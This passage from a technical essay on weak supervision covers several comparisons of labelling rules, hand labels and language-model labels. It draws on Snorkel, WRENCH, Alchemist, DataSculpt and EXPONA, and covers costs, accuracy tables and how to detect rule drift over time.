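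Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of hand labels. With fewer than five labels per class, COSINE, one of the strongest weak supervision methods, did better than direct training. With ten per class, direct training won on three of the four text-classification tasks. On tasks about relations between terms, direct training needed 10 to 20 labels per class to catch up. For finding names in text, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

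This comparison puts COSINE at some disadvantage, because it used the hand labels only for validation. In a further experiment, the weakly supervised models also trained on the hand labels at the end. The simplest method gained the most and matched or beat the elaborate ones. With 50 labels per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, the rules added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

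Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the study with their own code and obtained similar results. The table gives their scores out of 100 for training on hand labels alone, training on the rules' labels with hand labels used only for validation, and training on the rules' labels and then on the hand labels. The numbers 5 and 50 refer to hand labels per class.

| Task | Hand, 5 | Rules, 5 | Both, 5 | Hand, 50 | Rules, 50 | Both, 50 |
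|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Business reviews | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Types of question | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| Chemical–protein relations | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Relations between nouns | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

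With five labels per class, the better way of using the rules adds between 9 and 21 points. With 50 per class, hand labels alone do as well or slightly better on three tasks. The rules still add three points on chemical–protein relations and six on relations between nouns, although that last task has only 178 validation labels, or about 20 per class rather than 50. The critique is therefore right that a few dozen labels per class usually remove most of the benefit, though not always all of it.

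### Hand labels that the totals leave out

A project can train a model without hand-labelled training data and still depend on thousands of hand labels. Snorkel's chemical–disease project had 888 labelled examples for development and 4,620 for testing, and the married-couples project had 2,796 for development and 2,697 for testing.

Teams consult the development labels while writing rules, and also use them to choose settings by training many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best validation score. Some teams also use hand labels to measure the rules' reliability instead of estimating it from the votes. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) takes this approach and estimates that it requires hundreds to thousands of labels, or a few hours of work for an in-house team. That is little work for a search engine whose neural network would otherwise need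 hundreds of millions of examples, but a much larger share of the work for a team that could have trained a good classifier on 1,000 labels.

A team needs test labels whether or not it writes rules, so they don't affect the crossover point. They limit how much of the total labelling cost the rules can save.

A team can get by with fewer hand labels if it uses the same ones first to write rules and then to train the model. The most useful labels for the final training are those that contradict the rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of hand labels that matched the rules' labels and usually got the best results at around 50%. Performance dropped substantially above 70%, because a hand label that matches the rules' label does little to correct the rules' errors.

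### Harder tasks and later crossovers

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang and colleagues accept the critique's measurements but argue that the old benchmarks are too easy. They found crossover points below 200 hand labels on four of six WRENCH datasets. Most of the six have only a few classes of similar size and require no specialist knowledge, so Zhang and colleagues added tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialised text.

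Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, and Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories. On both, the crossover point was above 1,000 hand labels. More careful rules raised the crossover point on chemical–protein relations from about 800 to about 1,600. The table gives accuracy on the two new datasets when a majority vote combines the rules.

| Hand labels | Banking77, hand only | Banking77, with rules | Hand labels | Amazon31, hand only | Amazon31, with rules |
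|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 | 362 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 | 725 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 | 1,451 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 2,902 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

On Banking77, the rules plus 250 hand labels scored 75.2%, the same as 500 hand labels alone, so the rules replaced 250 labels. Interpolating between the other rows gives roughly 190 to 360 labels on Banking77 and 200 to 500 on Amazon31. Banking77 has 209 rules, so each one replaced only one or two labels on average. On Amazon31, the rules stayed ahead for thousands of labels, but mostly by less than a percentage point, so a crossover point above 1,000 doesn't mean that the rules replaced 1,000 labels.

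The table leaves out the roughly 250 labelled examples that the rule-writers also consulted for each of these datasets. Counting them would cancel most of the saving if a team used them only to write the rules. If the team also trained on them, the Banking77 figures suggest that it could reach about 75% accuracy, compared with 57% from the same labels without rules.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is about 13 per class, close to the critique's ten, and at that point the rules add only 1.6 points. On Amazon31, the gap is down to one point at about 23 labels per class. Both papers find that rules help most when each class has few hand labels, that elaborate training methods rarely beat simple ones, and that training on the available hand labels improves the result. They disagree mainly about which tasks are typical. Labelling ten examples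 per class takes very little work for two classes, but for 77 it means at least 770 labels, and far more if some classes are rare.

The rules had their clearest advantage in finding unfair contract terms. A law student wrote these rules using a development set of 24 examples. Direct training on hand labels never caught up, and was still more than 20 F1 points behind with all 200 available labels. More than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, so 200 random labels would contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Accuracy was almost the same with the rules (91.4%) as without them (91.3%), because they mainly helped with the rare classes.

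Labelling randomly chosen sentences is a weak baseline for a task like this, because a lawyer could find rare terms much faster by searching the contracts for suspicious phrases and labelling only the matches. That search would rely on something like a labelling rule, but the lawyer would still decide how to label each matching sentence.

### Splitting a labelling budget

A team can also buy some labels of each kind. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between many weak labels and a few good ones. They set the price of a correct label at an arbitrary $1 and of a weak one at 10 cents. A small language model produced the weak labels, and a larger one, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on them and then on the correct labels. Averaged over five tasks, the best strategy depended on the budget:

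- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The team could afford too few labels of either kind to finish training the model, so the larger number was worth more.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. Weak labels gave the model most of what they could teach it, and correct labels then improved it further.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels, because there were enough to train the model well without the errors in the weak ones.

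In a related comparison on three of the tasks, the best mix of labels for $257 was about 90% weak (roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones) and reached 77% accuracy.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions, 256 correct labels drew out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while the smaller version still gave unreliable results with 1,024. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, so weak labels did not help at any budget. Weak supervision may have less to offer as pretrained models improve, at least on tasks that the models have already learned.

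These prices don't transfer directly to labelling rules. They leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeller on each task. Rules also take a lot of work to write but almost none to apply to another example, so a team that has them can use as many weak labels as it likes. The team therefore has to choose between spending an expert's time on writing rules and spending it on labelling examples.

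Choosing examples well can reduce the number of expert labels a team needs. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), describes a Google Research (2025) project that replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. The experts labelled examples near the boundary between classes, where the model struggled. According to the summary, the model's agreement with experts rose by 55% to 65%.

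### Asking a language model for the labels

The comparisons so far are only between rules and hand labelling. A team can now also describe the classes in a prompt and have a language model label every example.

In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with rules that their system, RuleCleaner, had repaired using a small set of hand labels. GPT-4o produced the most accurate labels on six of seven datasets. The exception was chemical–protein relations, where the repaired rules scored 37.9% and GPT-4o scored 27.4%. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did poorly on that task and on unfair contract terms, but well on Amazon reviews, which may have been in its training data. Both studies used a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence that current models would fail on specialised text.

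Li and colleagues consider GPT-4o's cost prohibitive because their experiments with it cost $254.42. But Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 short TikTok comments, about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, labelling as many examples as in DryBell's product task would cost about $7,000, although longer texts would cost more.

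Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments. The training labels came from crowd workers, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, a model with downloadable weights. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowd workers | $316 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
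| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | Own hardware | 73.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

With about 25,000 labels, GPT-5.2 did better than the crowd workers on three of the four models and cost less than a tenth as much. The crowd workers were not experts, though, and only one worker labelled each training comment.

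The wording of the task also mattered. One prompt asked for a single judgement, while another asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With 3,800 labels, asking two questions raised F1 by 1.8 to 5.0 points, but with the full set the difference was at most 2.1 points. Hakimi and colleagues had split the question because human annotators rarely agreed when asked a single one.

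People still had to label 1,200 comments for tuning and testing, which cost about $100, and filtering the comments by topic cost another $6. These expenses bring the total to about $134 with GPT-5.2's labels and $422 with human ones, and reduce the saving from nine-tenths to about two-thirds.

The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when wrong. They made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more mistakes.

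Other studies give mixed results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), training on 1,497 human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than training on the same number of model labels. Using 7.6 times as many model labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, for less than $0.70 in fees. According to the review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), media bias classifiers trained on 48,330 model labels came close to or beat those trained on experts' labels.

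*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) studies how to check compliance with accounting standards. In it, a search model trained on 4,930 pairs on which language models agreed did about as well as one trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. The margins of error were wide enough that either model could be substantially better.

Language models can also write the training examples themselves. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that model-written examples were as useful as human-labelled ones up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, scores kept rising with human-labelled data but began to level off with model-written data.

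Some projects let a model label part of the data and leave the rest to people. For one type of video violation, *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) estimates that this could save at most 38.2% of human labelling. One of the paper's labelling models relied on large amounts of hand-labelled data and was still improving when it had used all the available data.

The baseline for rules is therefore stronger than it was in 2019. For ordinary text, a careful prompt and a few dozen hand labels per class are worth trying first. Rules remain attractive when they can use information that the prompt can't include, such as Google's internal statistics, or when someone needs to see exactly why an example received its label.

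### What Snorkel AI sells now

Investors valued Snorkel AI at $1 billion in August 2021. At the time, Fortune (2021) described its business as data labelling and gave the example of financial firms labelling documents with keywords. By November 2026, the company's home page, *We build the data that pushes the frontier*, was advertising experts' worked solutions, rankings of model outputs, rubrics and simulated work environments to AI developers. Another of its pages offers "expert-authored datasets and environments". OpenAI's partner page, *Snorkel AI*, calls the company a "frontier AI data lab".

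This is limited evidence about the value of labelling rules, because the product has changed along with the customers. A keyword rule can mark a contract clause as unfair, but it can't produce an expert's solution to a difficult engineering problem. Still, the company, which was founded to replace hand labels, now prominently sells human expertise. It also still uses written criteria, including automatic tests and rubrics that it offers for grading models' work. When reviewers disagree, it settles the dispute and revises the rubric.

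## The work of writing rules, by experts and by language models

A count of the hand labels that rules replace omits the time experts spend on those rules. Ratner and colleagues measured that time at a workshop where researchers new to Snorkel learned the method and wrote their first rules in one day.

### A day of writing rules and a day of labelling

The workshop was for researchers who wanted to extract facts from biomedical text. The Snorkel team invited 15 people from 33 team applications. All could program in Python, and 12 rated their skill as intermediate or better. Six were newcomers or beginners in machine learning, and nine were at that level in text mining.

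The first day lasted seven hours. Participants spent most of it in classes and had 2.5 hours in total to write rules. They were given template code for testing the rules and a small hand-labelled development set. Their task was to find news sentences that describe two people as married. The median participant wrote ten rules, and the median rule was two lines long.

For comparison, the team simulated seven hours of hand labelling, or about 2,500 labels. It drew 15 random samples of that size from sentences that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had already labelled. It then trained a model on each sample. The scores are in F1.

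| | Participants' rules | 2,500 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Eight participants, just over half, did at least as well as the hand-labelled models. When the team drew 55 samples instead of 15, the average score for hand labels rose to 22.5 and the best score to 34.1, still far below the best participant's.

The team also reports that participants built models 2.8 times faster than they could have by hand labelling. This figure appears to be seven hours of hand labelling divided by 2.5 hours of rule writing, which leaves out 4.5 hours of instruction. A newcomer would have spent seven hours on either method, so the time saving applies only to people who already know how to write rules.

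The study was small, covered one task, and included only people who could program. It did not test specialist expertise, since anyone can judge whether a sentence describes a marriage. In a specialised field, hand labels from experts cost more than crowd workers' labels, which favours rules, but the rules may also be harder to write.

The comparison favours hand labelling in one respect and rules in another. Three crowd workers judged each sentence and the majority decided the label, so 2,500 labels took about 21 hours of work, not seven. One person labelling alone would probably have made more mistakes. But the models did not start from a pretrained language model. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a pretrained model would learn far more from 2,500 labels, so rules would probably have a smaller advantage today, if any.

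The participants who did best tended to have a postgraduate degree, strong Python skills and some experience of machine learning. Experience with text mining made no difference. With so few participants, some of these patterns could be due to chance. Apart from writing broad negative rules, which the weakest participants lacked, the most successful approach was to list a few words that suggest each answer. The Snorkel team's own rules were of the same simple kind but matched the text more accurately and led to an F1 of 54.2.

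An earlier test was closer to specialist work. In 2016, Ratner and colleagues held a hackathon where a handful of bioinformatics researchers, with no labelled training set, wrote rules to find disease names in text. In under eight hours, they produced labels for a model that came within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels. The organisers attributed most of the gap to the step that picks out phrases for the rules to judge, which had missed some diseases. They did not test how well a model would have done if the same people had spent eight hours labelling by hand.

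### Tools that reduce the effort

Snorkel's developers found that users wanted either much more freedom than the first rule templates allowed or much less. So they let users write any Python function or fill in a template. With one kind of template, a single line of code turns a whole resource, such as a database with many sections, into hundreds of rules.

Simple text patterns accounted for most of the performance on the chemical–disease task, reaching an F1 of 42.3 on their own. Adding rules that look up pairs in a database raised it to 44.3, and adding rules about where the words appear in the document raised it to 45.3. Much of the effort in a project like this goes into finding and testing good patterns, and several tools are designed to shorten that search.

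One approach is to let experts explain their labels. Babble Labble, described in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asks a person to label an example and give the reason in an ordinary sentence, which a parser translates into a rule. If someone writes that a couple is married because "his wife" appears between the two names, the rule looks for those words in all the other sentences. In Ruler, which Evensen and colleagues built, the user highlights the relevant words in a document and the program proposes rules from them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *DALL* that models built with Ruler are about as good as those built from hand-coded rules.

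Snuba needs a small set of hand labels instead of explanations. A person chooses simple properties for it to measure in each example. Snuba fits many small classifiers to these properties, and each one becomes a rule that abstains when its confidence is low. Snuba stops adding rules when they no longer improve the labels.

Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, compared Snuba with a small neural network trained directly on the same hand labels, using five two-class tasks. Snuba's labels led to a better end model on only one task, YouTube spam, where it scored 77.8 against 71.3. On spam text messages, it scored 46.1 against 96.2. This test comes from the developers of a rival system, however.

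Other tools choose which examples the expert sees. IWS proposes rules, asks the expert which ones look useful, and learns from the answers what to propose next. Nemo chooses the unlabelled example that is most likely to inspire a good rule:

x\* = arg maxₓ Σ P(λ | x) × Ψ(λ)

Here P(λ | x) is the estimated chance that the expert will write rule λ after reading example x, Ψ(λ) is the estimated value of adding that rule, and the sum runs over the possible rules.

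In *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, researchers at the University of Toronto tested Nemo's selection method with a language model in place of the expert. It led to a better end model than random selection on only three of 12 datasets. In a task that involved sorting questions by type, the method kept choosing questions that begin with "what is" because it predicted that the language model would write a rule about that phrase. The language model didn't, and the method had no way to adjust its predictions. This process produced three or four rules on average, and the end model's accuracy was 19%, compared with 46% for random selection. Human experts may write rules closer to those the method predicts, so these results are a poor guide to how well Nemo works for people.

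DALL, which combines several of these ideas, has users fill in a form instead of writing code. They first group phrases by meaning, for example putting "agree with" and "trust" in a group called "support" and "not" in a group called "negation". They then write rules that link a group, or a sequence of groups, to a label. A rule that matches only "support" would label the sentence "I do not agree with Smith being president" as "in favour", but a longer rule that matches "negation" followed by "support" takes priority, so the label is "against".

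The program then shows the user examples where the rules disagree, where no rule assigns a label, or where a classifier trained on the current labels has low confidence. A language model suggests more phrases, new rules, and labels for individual examples.

Li and colleagues tested DALL with 36 people with computer science backgrounds, in four groups of nine. One group used DALL, one used Snorkel, and one labelled each example by hand. On 370 restaurant reviews, the DALL group reached about the same accuracy as the hand labellers. The Snorkel group improved quickly at first, then levelled off well below both. On 10,000 further texts, the DALL group needed substantially less time to reach 85% accuracy. The fourth group, which reused its rules from the restaurant reviews, reached high accuracy quickly.

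DALL users could also correct single labels, so their advantage didn't come only from better rules. To separate the effects, the team asked 18 of the participants to sort news articles by topic, using versions of the program with different parts switched off. Each version had only about six users. Those who could only write rules stopped improving early and complained that they kept seeing examples their rules already covered. Accuracy was higher when the program chose which examples to show, and the language model's suggestions raised it further and saved time.

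### Language models as authors of rules

Since a rule is a short program, a developer can also ask a language model to write it. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) describes an early attempt, which used OpenAI's code-writing model Codex to write rules for six tasks that already had rules written by people.

The generated rules covered far more examples than the human rules. Coverage rose from 25.8% to 100% on the married-couples task and from 40.5% to 100% on spam text messages. But the generated rules were usually less accurate. The team tried five kinds of prompt on each task, and 26 of the 30 resulting sets of rules had a lower average accuracy than the human set.

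One of the generated rules shows how both results can arise. It labels a YouTube comment as spam if the comment contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", so it would mark "I like this song" as spam. It labels all other comments as not spam, although the prompt allowed it to abstain, so it covers every comment.

Huang and colleagues therefore tried keeping the human rules and using the generated ones only where the human rules all abstained. With the basic prompt, the end model's average F1 on text messages rose from 60.3 to 63.9 across five label models. The whole gain came from FlyingSquid, which had scored 5.7 with the human rules. Across the other four label models, the average fell from 73.9 to 68.0. Average F1 on married couples rose from 20.3 to 24.3, and accuracy on news topics fell from 82.4% to 80.4%.

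The same group's next system, Alchemist, uses only generated programs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The ALCHEmist*, asked GPT-3.5 for ten programs per task, merged their votes with Snorkel and trained a small end model. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 to label every example directly and trained the same kind of end model on those labels. The programs cost less than one cent per task. Scores are accuracy, except for text messages, where they are F1.

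| Task | Direct labels | Programs | Cost of direct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of cancer in documents | 71.6 | 96.8 | $15.93 |
| Sentiment in French | 61.1 | 69.0 | $0.64 |
| Topics of medical abstracts | 31.1 | 34.6 | $1.94 |
| YouTube spam | 87.1 | 89.1 | $0.10 |
| Sentiment in financial texts | 64.1 | 66.0 | $0.20 |
| Spam text messages | 90.7 | 90.0 | $0.24 |
| Film reviews | 73.7 | 66.2 | $3.40 |
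| Business reviews | 84.5 | 57.5 | $3.87 |

The team reports an average relative improvement of 12.9%, but this covers only the five tasks where the programs did better. Across all eight tasks, the average is 2.7%. The cost savings are much more consistent. With GPT-4, a more expensive model, labelling the 7,569 cancer documents directly would have cost over $1,200, whereas ten programs cost $0.70.

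The programs did worst on reviews. One reason may be that reviewers often express an opinion without obvious opinion words. Lam and colleagues cite a reviewer who complains that a business has closed to the public while its website still lists it as open. No rule from Alchemist voted on this review, because the rules look for phrases such as "terrible" or "highly recommend". Yet when Lam and colleagues ran Alchemist themselves, its end model scored 84.1 on business reviews, far above the original 57.5. Results evidently vary widely with the set-up and the particular programs the model writes.

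DataSculpt, the system from the Toronto study, shows a language model 50 texts, one at a time, and prompts it for each text's label and the words or patterns that reveal it. Each answer can become several rules. The table compares end models trained on human-written rules with those trained on rules from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores are F1 for the tasks on text messages, married couples and chemicals that cause diseases, and accuracy for the others.

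| Task | Human rules | GPT-3.5 rules | GPT-4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 88.7 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| Spam text messages | 86.5 | 82.9 | 85.3 |
| Film reviews | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Business reviews | 84.7 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| News topics | 83.5 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| Types of question | 58.9 | 46.0 | 56.5 |
| Married couples | 18.1 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Relations between nouns | 72.6 | 81.1 | 74.5 |
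| Chemical–protein relations | 54.3 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 54.7 | 21.7 | 33.7 |

GPT-4's rules did better than the human ones on half the tasks. They failed most clearly on the two biomedical tasks, where experts are scarce and automation would help most. The datasets are public, and the Toronto team suspects that the models had memorised some of the answers, so they could do worse on a company's private data. But the models are from 2023, and newer ones may be better at biomedicine.

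DataSculpt also depends on hand labels, although it calls its task automatic rule design. It discards any rule that is less than 60% accurate on a labelled validation set, and these sets ranged from 120 to 12,000 examples. Without this check, the score for relations between nouns fell from 81.1 to 49.6, but the chemical–disease score rose. The check is useful partly because a model can mislabel a text and still propose a good rule. For example, it might wrongly read "will never come again" as praise, yet propose "come again" as a sign of a positive review, which is usually right.

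Lam and colleagues' own system, EXPONA, uses a language model for only one of its three kinds of rule: keyword programs, which GPT-4.1 writes. The other two kinds are small classifiers trained on hand labels, one kind using word frequencies and the other using meaning. The classifiers vote only when they are confident enough. EXPONA then tests all the rules on the hand labels and, within each kind, keeps those whose accuracy is at least 90% of the best rule's.

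The team compared the systems on 11 datasets, each with hand labels for about 1.5% of the examples. EXPONA covered 98.9% of examples on average, and labelling 1,000 examples cost between half a cent and 13 cents. Its end models beat those of Alchemist and DataSculpt on nearly every task. However, a small neural network trained only on the hand labels also beat both on seven of the 11 datasets. Alchemist doesn't need hand labels, so it may still suit a project that has none.

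EXPONA matched or beat the small network on all 11 datasets, but the median gain was about two points. The two largest gains, of 16 and 11 points, came on tasks with 18 and 87 hand labels. This fits the earlier evidence that rules help most when hand labels are very scarce.

In further tests, the team found that letting the rules abstain raised the YouTube score from 78.2 to 87.0, which supports the suspicion that Codex's rules voted too often. The choice of model to write the rules mattered less. On film reviews, the score was 75.6 with rules from GPT-5 and 71.7 with rules from Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run on a single computer. The other two kinds of rule stayed the same in this test, so they may have made up for some of the smaller model's weaknesses.

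### Language models as the rules themselves

A language model can also act as a rule directly. In *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), a team from Snorkel AI, Stanford and Brown University describes rules that consist of a question and a label map. The question goes to the model along with each example. The map turns the model's reply into a vote or an abstention. To find spam comments, for example, an expert might write three such rules:

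| Question about the comment | If the reply is "yes" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ask the reader to do something? | spam | – |
| Does it refer to the writer's own channel? | spam | – |
| Does it talk about a song? | not spam | – |

The comment "Subscribe to my channel!" would get two votes for spam and one abstention. A "no" usually leads to an abstention because plenty of spam doesn't ask the reader to do anything, and neither do most innocent comments. The label model estimates how much to trust each question, just as it does for rules in code.

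This approach suits ideas that are easy to state but hard to code. To detect requests, a programmer would have to list "subscribe", "click here", "check out" and many other phrases. The language model can recognise a request in wording that nobody listed.

The team translated rules from the WRENCH benchmark into questions and put them to versions of GPT-3 and T0, an openly available model. End models trained on labels from the best T0 model scored 7.1 points higher on average than those trained on labels from the original code. Asking several indirect questions also worked better than asking directly whether a comment was spam. The paper gives the average gain over the direct question as 19.5% fewer errors in one place and 20.2 percentage points in another. These must be different comparisons, because removing 19.5% of the errors can't raise accuracy by more than 19.5 points.

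The separate questions helped partly because the model's mistakes on them were only weakly correlated, whereas the mistakes of different models answering the same question are more strongly correlated. Today's models are much better at the direct question, so the gain is probably smaller now, but it may not have disappeared. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of hostile comments, splitting one judgement into two questions still helped when the training set was small.

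### Cost, repairs and accuracy compared

Having a language model write rules as code is far cheaper than having it apply the rules itself. To get ten coded rules, a team makes about ten requests, however many examples it has. If the model itself acts as the ten rules, the team needs ten replies for every example. For the 7,569 cancer documents in Alchemist, that would be 75,690 requests, or about $12,000 at the GPT-4 price in that study.

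The difference matters less as prices fall. At the price that Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2's labels, asking ten questions about each of their comments would cost around $280. Putting several questions into one request would reduce the cost further. In both cases, the spending stops once the end model is ready, because it can classify new examples without the language model.

Code is also easier to inspect and repair. Anyone who reads the Codex spam rule can see that the word "like" will cause errors, delete it and rerun the rule at no cost. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw when they asked GPT-4o for a program to tell photographs of land birds from those of water birds. The program compared the amounts of green and blue in the picture, so it was classifying the background instead of the bird. To remedy this, they asked the language model which features matter, such as the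 shape of the feet, and had a separate image model score each photograph for those features. The program then used the scores instead of the colours.

With a prompted rule, a person can read the question but can't see how the model reached its reply. If the replies are wrong, the usual fix is to reword the question and pay to run it again. Small changes in wording can alter the replies in ways that are hard to predict.

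Labelling rules written as readable code are of little use if there are too many for anyone to have time to read. In Lam and colleagues' tests, DataSculpt produced 6,241 rules for one set of medical abstracts. Alchemist produced 210 for the same task, few enough for one person to check in a day or two.

These studies don't compare model-written code with prompted rules using the same model and data, so the evidence on their relative accuracy is indirect. Prompted rules did better than human-written code on WRENCH, while model-written code beat human-written code on only about half the tasks in the Toronto study. Prompted rules should have the greatest advantage where meaning depends on context, as in reviews. Code can do better than asking a model for each label directly when a few words determine the label, as with the cancer documents. Neither approach supplies knowledge that the model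 lacks, and GPT-4o's poor labels for chemical–protein relations suggest that prompted rules would also do poorly on that task.

For a new project on ordinary text, it makes sense to start with a direct prompt and add separate questions if the replies are unreliable. Generated code is better when the dataset is very large, when the text can't leave the organisation's computers, or when someone must be able to see why an example received its label.

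### What people still supply

Someone still has to decide what the classes mean. A text-message advert may be spam to one person but welcome to another who signed up for it. A link to a music video is more suspicious on a news site than on a video site. A language model can apply different definitions of spam, but someone has to specify which one the project needs. Alchemist's prompts therefore state the task and what each output means, and users can add definitions, keywords or an expert's own rules.

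Most of these systems also need examples. DataSculpt's standard prompt contains one labelled example per class, along with keywords that a person wrote for it, and its accuracy check needs many more labels. EXPONA used between 18 and 1,800 hand labels to build and select its rules. For prompted rules, the expert writes the questions, decides what each reply implies, and revises both using a development set of a few dozen to a few hundred examples.

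The final check also relies on human labels. In Lam and colleagues' test on financial comments, one writer thanked two technology stocks for "a nice reversal". Most of EXPONA's 60 rules abstained or voted "neutral", so the merged label was "neutral". The researchers could count this as a mistake only because the dataset already had the correct label, "positive".

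## Keeping rules correct when the task or the data changes

A set of rules that labels well today may label badly next year, even if nobody edits it. A spam-filtering team might redefine spam to exclude messages from a channel's own sponsor. The data might drift, for example if spammers switch from "check out my channel" to "link in my profile". A resource that a rule relies on might also change. An update to a sentiment analyser, for instance, can alter a rule's votes on unchanged comments. Hand labels also go out of date when the definition or the data changes, but software updates don't alter them.

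### What a team can see from the votes

Suppose that a team stores a fixed set of unlabelled examples and reruns its rules on them every week, along with that week's new examples. If nobody has edited the rules, the votes will change as follows:

| What has changed | Votes on stored examples | Votes on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the class | Same | Same |
| Data | Same | Often different |
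| Resource behind a rule | Usually different | Usually different |

Changing the definition of a label doesn't change the votes, because the rules and the examples stay the same. Someone therefore has to tell the rule-writers about the new definition.

Drift often lowers a rule's coverage. If spammers dropped the phrase "check out", the rule that looks for it would vote less often. But its coverage would also fall if the spammers left the site, and then the rule would need no repair. Drift can also leave coverage unchanged. If ordinary users started using "check out" to recommend songs, the rule might vote as often as before but be wrong more often.

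Changes in a resource that a rule uses are the easiest to detect, because a fixed rule should always give the same vote on the same example. Comparing old and new votes can reveal such a change, but it doesn't show whether the new votes are better or worse.

Agreement rates can sometimes show which rule has deteriorated. In the earlier example, three independent rules, P, Q and R, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If drift lowers P's accuracy to 60%, its agreement with Q falls from 74% to 56% and its agreement with R from 66% to 54%. Q and R still agree on 62% of examples. The three-rule formula then gives P a squared *a* value of 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.04, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60%. The team could find the faulty rule without any hand labels, as long as the rules still make their mistakes independently.

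### Estimating accuracy while it changes

The 2016 theorem on data programming assumes that each rule is equally accurate across all its votes, so adding examples always improves the estimates. If a rule's accuracy changes over time, its old votes reflect its past accuracy. A team can use only the most recent n examples, but it then has to choose n.

With few examples, chance has a large effect. The measured product of two rules' *a* values is typically off by about 1/√n. With many examples, the estimate lags behind. If the true product moves steadily by δ per example, the average over the last n examples is out of date by about δn/2. The total error is therefore roughly

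1/√n + δn/2

which is smallest when n = δ^(−2/3). If the product moves by 0.01 for every 1,000 examples, the best choice is about 2,150 examples, with an error of about 0.03. If it moves ten times as fast, the best choice is about 460 examples, with an error of about 0.07. An error of that size would make the estimate for P useless in the example above, where its product with R is only 0.08.

Older data can't reduce this error, but collecting data faster can, because less drift then occurs between examples. In practice, a team doesn't know δ, but it can compare estimates from short and long periods. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the rules have probably changed and the team should use the shorter period. Fu and colleagues' triplet method is fast enough for a team to repeat this calculation continually.

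### Google's wider product category

Bach and colleagues' paper on DryBell describes a Google engineering team whose classifier found references to a category of products. A strategic decision then widened the category to include many accessories and parts. Examples that labellers had marked as outside the category might now belong in it, so the team had to relabel or discard all the negative examples.

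The old positive labels were still correct, since the wider category included everything in the narrower one. Yet using them slightly lowered the new classifier's F1. Bach and colleagues call the episode a "near-instantaneous depreciation of a significant labeling investment", but don't explain why F1 fell. One likely reason is that the old positives included few of the newly added accessories and parts, so they weren't representative of the new category.

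Discarding the negatives would have left very few labels. Only 1.48% of examples in this task's test set were positive, and at that rate, 50,000 old labels would include more than 49,000 negatives. Rechecking them at ten seconds each, the pace of the crowd workers on the married-couples task, would take about 137 hours. The team could save time by searching the negatives for the names of accessories and rechecking only the matches.

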